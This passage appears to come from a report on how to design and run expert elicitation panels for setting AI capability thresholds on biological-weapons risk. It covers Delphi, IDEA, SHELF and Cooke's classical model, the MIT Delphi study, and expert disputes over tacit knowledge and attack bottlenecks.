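A convener who needs an estimate has to ask participants for one. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated yearly deaths from attacks in which a lone person starts an epidemic. Eleven reviewers also gave their own estimates at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Six were subject experts and five were superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts.

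This is the only one of these exercises that produced numerical estimates, and it needed only 11 reviewers. The estimates are of risk, though, and don't set a capability threshold. Reviewers may also keep their estimates too close to the author's if they see the author's figures first.

A multi-round panel can reduce this problem by collecting private answers before anyone sees a summary, but it takes a lot of time. A member who spends ten minutes on each of the 24 estimates works for four hours in the first round alone, so a convener usually has to pay members and accept a small panel.

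### A list without a recorded panel

The best-known list of worrying biological capabilities began as a paper rather than a meeting. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and five colleagues (2024) took the categories of hazardous research that US policy already recognised and listed, for each one, AI capabilities that might achieve the same result. A journal version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), updated the list to match newer US policy and advised evaluators to begin with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic.

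For part of this work, Pannu and colleagues relied on expert committees, using earlier studies by the US National Academies and the work of a federal advisory board, which had spent years deciding which experiments deserve special review. But they made the step from dangerous experiments to dangerous AI capabilities themselves, and they call the result "illustrative, not exhaustive". They also argue that developers should fix thresholds before testing a model, but they didn't propose any levels. In the 2024 version, they concede that it is difficult to define numerically how much a model must speed up dangerous work.

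A later document makes the list sound more like a panel's verdict. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), submitted to the US AI Safety Institute, names five capabilities that experts from five fields "agreed to consider particularly concerning". The Center does not report how many experts there were or how they reached agreement. For support, it cites the 2024 paper and a comment in *Nature*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues' *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024). The comment's five writers worked at the Center and at RAND.

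The list may well be right, since naming capabilities seems to be what experts do best. But "agreed" could mean anything from a vote to an exchange of emails.

Pannu and colleagues' 2024 paper records one numerical threshold, which came from a developer. They looked at what 12 AI developers had published by March 2024 and found safety thresholds from only two, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's rule at the time required the company to consult relevant experts if people below expert level improved their accuracy on advanced weapons-related questions by more than 25% compared with using Google alone. The experts were there to discuss results that crossed the threshold rather than to set it.

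### Whom to invite

Answering the example question about three biology graduates with a year and $100,000 requires at least four kinds of knowledge. Laboratory biologists know how often experiments fail and where beginners get stuck, but they may never have studied attackers or used the latest model. Specialists in weapons and biodefence know what past groups attempted and how authorities might stop such groups, but those who have spent their careers on state programmes may find it hard to imagine what three graduates would do.

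AI evaluators know what a model can do in tests and how its results change with more computing power, but they may be too ready to assume that a high test score carries over to laboratory work. Forecasters are practised at turning vague beliefs into probabilities, but they depend on the other panel members for facts. Whether they forecast better than specialists should be judged from the evidence on past panels.

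The Johns Hopkins Center similarly concluded after its 2023 meeting that developers understand their models best, while biosecurity experts inside and outside government are better placed to judge the nature and likelihood of pandemic threats. Some studies leave out one of these groups. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* criticizes assessments of AI and biological risk because they "are not always informed by true experts" in AI algorithms or in biological data. The average of a panel's estimates does not show whether one of these groups was missing.

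Adding people helps less than it seems to. Suppose every expert's error has the same variance, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$. Then averaging $n$ answers is worth as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth about 2.7 independent ones and fifty are worth about 3.2. No number of experts could be worth more than 3.3. If a convener instead found ten people with less in common, so that the correlation fell to 0.1, they would be worth 5.3. The correlations here are invented, but people who trained together, read the same reports and attend the same meetings probably do make similar mistakes. A convener with money for forty more invitations would often do better to spend it on finding ten people from elsewhere.

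Splitting an attack into stages can leave few answers for each stage. If 12 members are divided evenly among four stages and each answers only for the stage they know, each stage gets three answers, and one unusual opinion can change the result a lot. The convener can recruit more people for the stage that matters most, or let members answer for neighbouring stages and record how confident they are.

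The countries panellists come from affect the accuracy of their estimates as well as the fairness of the process. Suppliers' checks and public health defences vary between countries, so a panel drawn from places where they are strong may underestimate how often an attack would succeed elsewhere. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The Paris workshop drew its participants from advanced industrial economies. Conveners can easily find experts in these countries because most AI developers are there, but a pandemic would harm people everywhere.

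### Employers, funders and earlier commitments

The statement about conflicts of interest influencing the setting of thresholds had the second-highest average agreement (1.54) of the 98 in the survey. The survey also gives a rough idea of how much a participant's employer can matter. Participants from the private sector were almost neutral on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.70). The confidence interval for that gap is wide, from about 0.4 to 1.2.

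If company staff supply about a fifth of the answers to that statement, as they did in the survey overall, the average is about 0.53. If they supply half, it falls to about 0.31, even though no one's views have changed. The two groups' averages had opposite signs on using computing power to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Company staff might know something that the others don't, or they might prefer rules that cost their employers less, but we can't tell which from the averages alone.

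Letting developers present evidence and answer questions while others give the estimates is better than excluding them. They have an obvious conflict of interest, but only they know what unreleased models can do. Other participants can have conflicts too. Biosecurity organisations raise money by pointing to the danger, and a biologist whose research would face new restrictions has a reason to play it down.

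Funders can influence a meeting before it starts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded and partnered on the FAS roundtable. One of its staff also wrote the advance paper on how to frame the risks, while FAS staff wrote the other two. FAS discloses all of this, and there is no sign that anyone distorted the findings. Still, how a question is framed affects the answers, and a convener could easily have asked someone with the opposite view to write a fourth paper.

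Earlier publications also commit experts to positions. Schuett and Koessler co-wrote the paper that recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and Schuett's survey then asked people about that idea. Consultation participants recommended that paper more often than any other. Specialists in a small field can hardly avoid such commitments. Schuett and colleagues used the usual remedy, which is to have outside researchers check the survey statements for bias.

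The National Academies publish biographies of committee members that cover more than their main employer. One describes a member's twelve years at Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, and a role advising a small venture capital firm that invests in biotechnology. Such a member may be the person who knows what companies can now do, and the biography lets readers consider the member's interests when judging their opinions.

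An official request can support a slower and more formal process, though it doesn't remove these problems. In 2023, the White House asked the National Academies to study how AI might increase biological risk. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) describes the resulting 2025 report, which proposed an "if–then" approach to monitoring new capabilities. Two of the paper's three writers work for the National Academies, so this is also an insider account.

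### Secrets and anonymity

Some of the best-informed people can't share what they know with a panel because it is classified. In October 2024 a US national security memorandum directed the Department of Defense to develop classified evaluations of whether AI models could create or worsen biological threats. If only two of a panel's twelve members have seen the results, those two will answer from evidence the others lack, and they can't explain to the others why they disagree.

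*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives an unclassified summary of a workshop held on 18 and 19 March 2026 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does national security research for the US government. Readers of a public summary like this can't rule out that some participants drew on knowledge they couldn't share. A convener can avoid this problem by restricting the panel to public evidence, so that another group could repeat the exercise. A closed panel with security clearances would be better informed, but its work would be almost impossible for outsiders to check. Running one panel of each kind and comparing their answers would show how much the secret evidence matters.

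Some unclassified information is also hazardous. If a panel divided an attack into stages, an attacker could learn from its full record which stage is hardest and what help to look for. Pannu and colleagues note that some companies withhold the content of their biological evaluations for similar reasons. They suggest that developers share evaluations with one another and with governments through secure channels. Participants at the FAS roundtable proposed publishing general findings while passing sensitive details to selected people. A threshold panel could, for example, publish its question, members and final range, but restrict access to its estimates for each stage.

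A panel needs separate rules for publishing participants' names and for attributing their answers. The Johns Hopkins Center published every participant's name and employer but held the meeting on a not-for-attribution basis, so nobody could report who had said what. In the OECD survey, answers were anonymous by default, and 54 people agreed to appear on a public list. Unattributed answers let a developer's employee say that the employer's threshold is too lax. But they offer little protection on a small panel, because if only one member comes from a developer, an average for "industry" is that person's answer.

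### Reading a participant list

The Johns Hopkins Center published a list of 51 participants and their employers. Of these, 23 were government officials (19 Americans and 4 members of the UK Cabinet Office), 9 worked for AI companies, 7 for the Center itself and 4 for RAND. The group was a sensible one for discussing US law, but would be a strange choice for estimating how often a novice's experiment fails. Because the list doesn't give participants' fields, a reader can't count how many had ever worked with a dangerous pathogen.

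Lists of names also show where groups of experts overlap. Five of the seven people who wrote the 2024 paper on priority capabilities attended this meeting, as did four of the five who wrote the *Nature* comment. Sella Nevo of RAND also attended, and later co-chaired the Paris workshop. Someone who counted the meeting, the paper and the comment as three separate groups would be counting several people two or three times. The field is small, so the overlap doesn't imply wrongdoing, but a reader should check the names before treating agreement between documents as independent.

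Readers of any participant list should also ask who chose the people, what they were asked to judge, and whether they approved the published text or only attended. The last question matters because the Johns Hopkins Center and FAS both state that their conclusions don't necessarily represent the participants' views. A convener who says that a panel agreed should be able to say how many members agreed and whether anyone could record a dissent.

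Nonresponse can also bias the results. In the OECD survey, 213 of the 379 people invited didn't take part. If people who consider thresholds useless were more likely to ignore the invitation, the survey overstates support for thresholds, and a list of respondents can't correct for that.

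## Running the elicitation

Once a convener has a question and a panel, they need to collect the answers without distorting them. The best-known procedures share most of their steps and differ mainly in whether the panel members talk to each other and how the convener arrives at a single answer.

### The common steps

The convener first sends the experts a briefing pack with the exact question, the definitions and the evidence everyone should know. For the question about 1,000 groups of biology graduates, the pack might contain uplift trial results and the model's test scores. It should include evidence on both sides, because busy experts may read little else.

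Training comes next, since many specialists never state a probability in their normal work. The facilitator explains, for example, that the true value has only a one-in-twenty chance of falling below the 5th percentile. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the researchers told experts that their three values would count as a 90% range with a best estimate inside it, and that the best estimate didn't have to sit in the middle. Estimates about attacks can be similarly lopsided, as when an expert thinks that about 2 groups in 1,000 would succeed but that 40 is possible.

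The members then try a few practice questions whose answers the facilitator can reveal at once. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time learns to widen them. Before the real questions begin, practice can also show who has misunderstood the task.

Each member now answers the real question privately and writes down the main reasons. The convener needs the reasons as much as the numbers. Suppose one member thinks 1 group in 1,000 would succeed because beginners fail at laboratory work, and another thinks 50 in 1,000 would because beginners could pay someone to do it. The two are picturing different scenarios, and the convener can fix that by stating whether the group may hire help.

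The convener shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, usually without names. Members discuss these in some procedures and only read them in others. Each member then privately revises or keeps their first answer. Both sets of numbers are worth saving, because otherwise nobody can tell what the feedback changed.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, panel members normally never meet. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes rounds that continue until the experts' estimates converge. Between rounds, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary that covers the arguments behind unusual answers. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

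In an experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest was about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the final estimates were accurate.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds conversation and drops the aim of convergence. Members study the question and answer it privately, then discuss their answers to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Each member then gives a second private estimate, and the convener combines these second estimates with a formula.

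For quantities, members using IDEA normally give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. The convener can use the last answer to rescale everyone's range to the same confidence level. If a member gives a range of 2 to 10 with a best estimate of 5 and is 60% sure of the range, the convener can multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60 to approximate a 90% range. The lower end becomes $5 - 3 \times 1.5 = 0.5$ and the upper end $5 + 5 \times 1.5 = 12.5$. This is crude, but better than treating a 60% range and a 90% range as equivalent.

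Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA for a question close to threshold-setting. They chose five exercises of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help if that exercise was the hardest the model could solve. Their answers give the kind of risk curve needed to set a threshold, but only for one stage of one kind of attack.

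The workshop took place online and lasted two hours. For each exercise, experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and enter a first estimate with a short reason, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise. The team split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. Of the twenty people invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question.

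The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, up from 25% without a model, and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. They also disagreed widely. Murray and colleagues discarded two people's answers after conversations confirmed that they had misread the question. IDEA's discussion is meant to catch such mistakes, but a five-minute discussion in a group of five gives each person only one minute to speak. The format seems workable for a pilot but much too hurried for setting a threshold.

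SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, goes further towards a shared answer. Each member privately gives a plausible range and values within it, such as a median and quartiles. The facilitator turns each member's values into a probability curve, shows the curves to the group and leads a discussion. The group then agrees on one curve to describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everything. Members don't have to adopt this curve as their own view, which makes it easier to agree honestly.

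A single curve is convenient, but it depends heavily on the facilitator, and a persuasive member can shift it a lot. If a panel used SHELF for a capability threshold, the convener should also publish the members' private curves. Otherwise readers couldn't tell whether the panel had agreed or compromised.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts before relying on them. *Expert elicitation*, an article on the method, presents it as a way to deal with the usual lack of data for checking experts' judgments. The convener mixes the target questions with seed questions. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the convener does or soon will. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the target questions. Cooke and Goossens describe applications with 45 expert panels, nearly all of which used seed questions.

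For each seed, an expert usually states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers create four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should land in the bins with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. After $N$ seeds, the convener counts the actual share in each bin, $s_i$, and measures the mismatch:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is then

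$$C = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2ND\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. In plain terms, $C$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck. Aspinall (2013), in *expert elicitation procedure*, presents it as a test of the hypothesis that the expert is well calibrated. A score near 1 means the answers fit that hypothesis, and a score near 0 means they don't.

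Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave very wide ranges every time. The information score corrects for this by comparing the expert's answer with a uniform spread over a range wide enough to hold everyone's answers. If $r_i$ is the share of that range that falls in bin $i$, the score for one question is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

and the convener averages it over the questions. Narrow ranges score higher. When answers span several orders of magnitude, as estimates of rare attacks do, the convener normally uses a logarithmic scale.

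An expert's weight is $C \times I$ divided by the sum of $C \times I$ across the panel. The convener can also set a minimum for $C$ and give no weight to anyone below it.

This invented example has ten seed questions, each with a percentage as its answer. The true values are 10, 30, 42, 46, 48, 52, 54, 58, 70 and 90. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three numbers for every question, and the comparison range is 0 to 100.

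| Expert | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | True values outside the range | Calibration $C$ | Information $I$ | $C \times I$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20, 50, 80 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 61% |
| Y | 40, 50, 60 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 38% |
| Z | 45, 50, 55 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |

A well-calibrated expert would miss about one time in ten. Z misses six times and has almost no influence, despite giving the most precise answers. Y misses four times and still gets 38% of the weight, which looks generous. With only ten seeds, though, a calibrated expert could miss four by chance, even if that is unlikely. If the same pattern held over twenty seeds, Y's calibration score would fall to about 0.006 and Y's weight to about 5%. The weights therefore depend on the number of seeds as well as on the experts' skill.

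Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers did significantly better on both scores when the questions were technical.

It is harder to show that weighting by these scores improves a panel's answers. The same 2022 paper points out that early comparisons with simple averaging judged the results by Cooke's own score, on the same seeds that had determined the weights, which favours the method. Researchers later repeated the comparison with 33 studies completed after 2006, using 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33. This avoided testing on the seeds used to set the weights, but the researchers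 still judged the results by Cooke's score.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports two further criticisms: the weights are sensitive to which seeds the convener chooses, and the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning that experts can sometimes get a better expected score by stating something other than what they believe. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane regard the model as the best-known method for evaluating experts' performance, but also call it "fairly demanding".

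### Seed questions for an attack that has never happened

A good seed question is similar to the target question, and its answer is available to the convener but not to the panel. The Brexit researchers used past changes in food prices. According to Research Outreach, conveners often take seeds from official reports that are not yet public. Conveners can't do this for a successful AI-assisted biological attack, so they have to base seeds on things that resemble parts of one.

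Unpublished trials with harmless laboratory tasks would probably be the best source of questions. Before the results came out, the convener could ask the experts how many of 100 beginners completed a task with a model's help, and how many did so without it. These questions closely resemble the target questions because they also concern novices, time limits and uplift. However, few such trials exist, and each supplies only a handful of numbers.

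Test scores for AI models are much more plentiful. To check simulated experts, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results. A convener could ask people the same kind of question about a biology test. Such questions aren't trivial. On Cybench, always guessing the other agents' average would give an average error of 20 percentage points. But someone who evaluates AI models could do well on these questions while knowing nothing about why experiments fail.

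Ordinary records could supply seed questions for other stages. A convener might ask how often new laboratory staff get a standard procedure to work on the first try, what share of suspicious test orders DNA suppliers caught in an audit, or how long health authorities took to detect past outbreaks.

The choice of seed questions largely determines how much weight each expert gets. If most seeds are about AI test scores, AI evaluators will get most of the weight, even for questions about laboratory work. Using separate seeds and weights for each stage would avoid this but take more time. Four stages with ten seeds each make 40 questions, and at three minutes per question the members would spend two hours on them before reaching the first real question. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes the general trade-off that more seeds allow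 better estimates of the experts' performance but take more of their time.

An expert's errors on the seed questions can also be correlated. An expert who underestimates the pace of AI progress may get ten models' scores wrong for that one reason, but the formula will count ten separate errors. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* proposes a correction for this problem, which earlier critics of the method had not discussed.

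Few good seed questions are available, so a convener would do better to use them to identify badly overconfident members than to calculate precise weights. Even a perfect score on them wouldn't show that someone can judge a whole attack, because nobody has tested that skill.

### How bias gets in

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. Murray and colleagues gave their experts the same 25% baseline, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study, so that any differences between the experts would reflect their views of the model. When the experts then answered 30–35% for current models, they may have thought the models gave little help, or they may have anchored on the baseline. The convener could have tested this by giving half the experts a different baseline and comparing the increases. But both groups followed the same process, so we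 can't tell from the pilot which explanation is right.

Panels usually guard against anchoring by collecting private answers before anyone sees a figure. Asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate should also help, since a member who starts with a best estimate may set the range by adding a little on either side. Neither step removes an anchor already in the briefing pack.

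Senior or confident people can dominate a discussion, and others may defer to them or never get to speak. Delphi avoids this by keeping everything written and anonymous. The Brexit researchers collected answers confidentially and presented them to the group anonymously. On a small specialist panel, however, members may guess who wrote what. When members do talk, smaller groups help. Murray and colleagues kept theirs small because groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion.

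Overconfident panel members give ranges that are too narrow. Training, practice questions and direct requests for extreme values are meant to widen those ranges before the panel reaches the real questions. Cooke's model goes further and gives less weight to members who stay overconfident. Telling members to give wide ranges doesn't solve the problem by itself, because an answer like "between 0 and 1,000 groups" is always correct but too wide to be useful.

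Pressure to agree is the hardest problem to deal with, because the feedback that lets members learn from each other also shows them where the majority is. A tired member in the third round may move to the median just to finish. Under the IDEA protocol, members don't have to reach consensus and they give their second answers privately, which is meant to limit the pressure. Showing members the reasons along with the numbers also helps, because they can then judge whether the majority has a good argument.

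Feedback can improve accuracy despite that risk. In a trial of IDEA published in 2018, Hemming and colleagues placed 76 participants in eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 future events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. When the outcomes became known, the answers that participants had revised after discussion were more accurate than their first ones. But the participants were estimating things that people regularly measure. A discussion can correct an error only if somebody in the group has the right information, and in biology there may be no such person.

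A convener can run a small version of this check with any panel by asking some seed questions in both rounds. If the revised answers are closer together but no closer to the truth, the members are probably conforming, and the convener should be wary of their agreement on the target question too.

### The MIT Delphi study

The largest recent Delphi study of AI risk is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The team surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three online rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

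For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safety measures and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Spreading points is a good way to record uncertainty, because someone who expects moderate harm but fears a disaster can express both.

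The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, except in one question about their top concerns. The number of qualified experts per risk therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This rule keeps out uninformed guesses, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks in their own specialty.

The team first tested the survey on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled it in. These tests led the team to raise the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, since some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The "severe" level still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. The team accepted this gap to avoid adding a sixth level.

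Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, some written by AI. They could then change their ratings. Many clearly read the comments, because they argued with them. One expert quoted two others and asked whether "harm" meant the total amount or the difference from a world without AI. This is the same problem of a missing baseline, and it came up after the experts had started rating. Feedback can reveal such a flaw, but the existing answers still mix the two meanings unless the convener rewords the question and asks it again.

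Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. This is good retention for a long survey, and better than the dropout in the single OECD survey on thresholds would have suggested. Getting people to start was harder. The team invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels where it could track responses, and 163 of them completed the survey.

Even modest attrition can look like a change of opinion. If 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% on average, and 58 of them, whose estimates averaged 5%, leave before the next round, the average rises to nearly 18% although nobody has changed their mind. A fair comparison uses only the people who answered in both rounds.

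The paper reports the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds. The team has made its data public, so others could measure this. They would have to interpret small changes with care, because the survey automatically filled in each expert's earlier answers. This saved the experts time but made keeping an answer the easiest choice, so an unchanged rating could reflect either a considered view or little thought. The severity ratings may also have had less revision than the others, since the supplement gives examples of feedback on vulnerability from rounds two and three but on severity only from round three.

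A threshold panel should also fix one definition of consensus before the first round and check how it works at the ends of the scale. For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. The paper's methods section also requires more than 60% to be exactly at the median, but the supplement gives this figure as 50%. They found much more consensus at the ends of the scale than in the middle, which could be partly due to the rule. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the answers must be 5, but a median of 3 doesn't require half the answers to be 3.

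For severity, the team reported averages instead of applying a consensus rule. For the category that includes cyberattacks and weapons, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21% without new measures (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with them. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so it doesn't mean the true risk has a 95% chance of being in that range.

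These numbers don't establish a capability threshold for biology. The category combines biological weapons with malware and autonomous weapons, and a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an expensive enough cyberattack would qualify. The experts weren't asked what a model would have to be able to do, who would use it, or how often attackers would succeed without it. Each expert also had to imagine how capable AI would become by 2030, so two who agreed about today's danger could still give different answers.

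Saeri and colleagues also did not ask the panel how much risk is acceptable. They describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the 24 risks, and stress that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Elsewhere they argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing American guidance on dam safety among other sources. That is a reasonable argument for a risk threshold, but it is their own and not a finding from the panel. MIT's web summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has a headline stating that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The text below it attributes the figure to the experts, but people who read only the headline will think the probability was measured.

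The same format could also work for a real threshold question. The experts would spread their 100 points over possible numbers of successful groups per 1,000, first for the baseline tools and then for several described levels of AI ability. Far fewer than 272 people could answer it, though, because only 84 claimed expertise in the category of cyberattacks and weapons, and the published breakdown doesn't show how many of those were biologists.

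## Where biologists, biosecurity specialists and AI researchers disagree

An average from a panel like MIT's combines answers from people who may disagree about what the terms mean, what the facts are or how much risk to accept. Four disputes about AI and biological weapons recur in the literature, and each affects where to set a capability threshold.

### Does a lack of hands-on skill still stop beginners?

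Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't easily write down, such as a sense of when an experiment is going wrong. If beginners need it to do laboratory work, even a model that gives perfect written advice may add little danger. If they don't need it, a threshold for non-experts should be much lower, and some models may have crossed it years ago.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessors gain a false sense of security from relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They list "elements of success" in technical projects, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, that a language model can put into words. In conversations with three models from 2024, they found that all gave accurate guidance for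 a demanding laboratory task with a live virus.

This evidence has gaps. One successful bomb-maker shows that an amateur can manage difficult chemistry, but not how many amateurs fail. Biological material is also more sensitive to handling than chemicals. The conversations tested only the advice, since no beginner tried to follow it.

Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives historical evidence against the view that AI lowers the skill needed to make biological weapons. A Soviet institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The plant's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to local conditions took a further three years. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners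 can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong.

The best reply is that a chatbot, unlike a written protocol, can answer questions. A plant producing a weapon for a state may also have had a harder job than a small group would. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side. The strength of the reply therefore depends largely on how much the visiting team helped by talking rather than by demonstrating, and her account doesn't separate the two.

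Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, and he expects AI assistants to do little to reduce the need for it until laboratory robots improve. "Weak" knowledge consists of tricks that people could write down but usually don't, and "communal" knowledge comes from combining several fields of expertise. He thinks AI could reduce the need for both weak and communal knowledge.

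Ouagrham-Gormley also writes about communal knowledge, but she means knowledge that a team creates by working together. No member fully possesses it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. A chatbot trained on the literature of ten fields might well supply communal knowledge in Sandbrink's sense but none in hers. Two panel members could therefore argue about communal knowledge without noticing that they mean different things by it.

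In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the evidence on models of roughly the same generation as those Brent and McKelvey assessed, and concluded that they posed no immediate risk. Both papers could be right, because they rely on different measurements. Peppin and colleagues looked at trials that compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. In OpenAI's trial, which had 100 participants, half of them with biology PhDs, the model gave no statistically significant advantage. Brent and McKelvey judged whether the models' advice was accurate, and accurate advice may add little to what is already online. However, a small trial can easily miss a real effect, and trials of 2024 models cannot establish what 2026 models do.

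Developers have also relied on the tacit-knowledge argument. Peppin and colleagues quote OpenAI's assessment that its o1 models "do not enable non-experts" to create biological threats because this requires hands-on skills the models cannot replace. A developer that gave up this argument would have to reclassify models even if their test scores stayed the same.

Laboratory experience doesn't settle the dispute either. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks recalls growing a live virus as a 19-year-old laboratory intern, which suggests that the skill barrier is modest, at least in an equipped laboratory. But the researcher thinks trained people are still needed for now, and cites a randomised trial in which language models didn't noticeably improve novices' overall success.

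### Do planning, materials or delivery limit attackers most?

An attacker also has to plan, obtain materials and deliver the result, and specialists disagree about which of these is hardest.

Peppin and colleagues argue that information is only an early part of the route to harm, and say they know of no empirical study linking better information to success at the later stages. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, had already responded to the objection that materials and equipment are the "true" bottleneck. It argued that automation and outsourcing may weaken the physical barriers, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected harm even if the barriers remain.

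The point about automation is a forecast, but an audit of suppliers could partly check the factual claim about getting around barriers. The claim about expected harm holds only if every other stage is possible. If there were no chance of obtaining materials, no amount of knowledge would increase expected harm.

The War on the Rocks writer emphasizes materials. Synthetic DNA is the only item on the supply list that points to a particular type of virus, so screening orders for it is the clearest way to intervene.

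Others worry more about planning and delivery. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, says the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side. Hailey Wingo, a researcher at a verification institute, thinks help with planning a release could be a bigger near-term risk than help with design. David Manheim, the founder of a research organisation, cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose 1995 chemical attack killed 14 people. He believes the attack could have killed far more if the cult had worked out how and where to carry it out. If they are right, tests of laboratory knowledge miss an important part of the danger.

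Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle is fitting the stages together, since each needs different skills and a failure at one can ruin the work done at another. Her argument is also a criticism of the usual practice of multiplying stage probabilities, because a list of stages can leave out the work of joining them. A convener could respond by adding integration as a separate stage.

Some specialists think motive is the main limit on biological attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks are extremely rare. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) challenged the assumption that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks.

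Motive affects the number of attempts rather than their chance of success, but the two may be linked. Sandbrink suggests that AI could lead more people to try just by making success look achievable.

### Do chatbots or biological design tools matter more?

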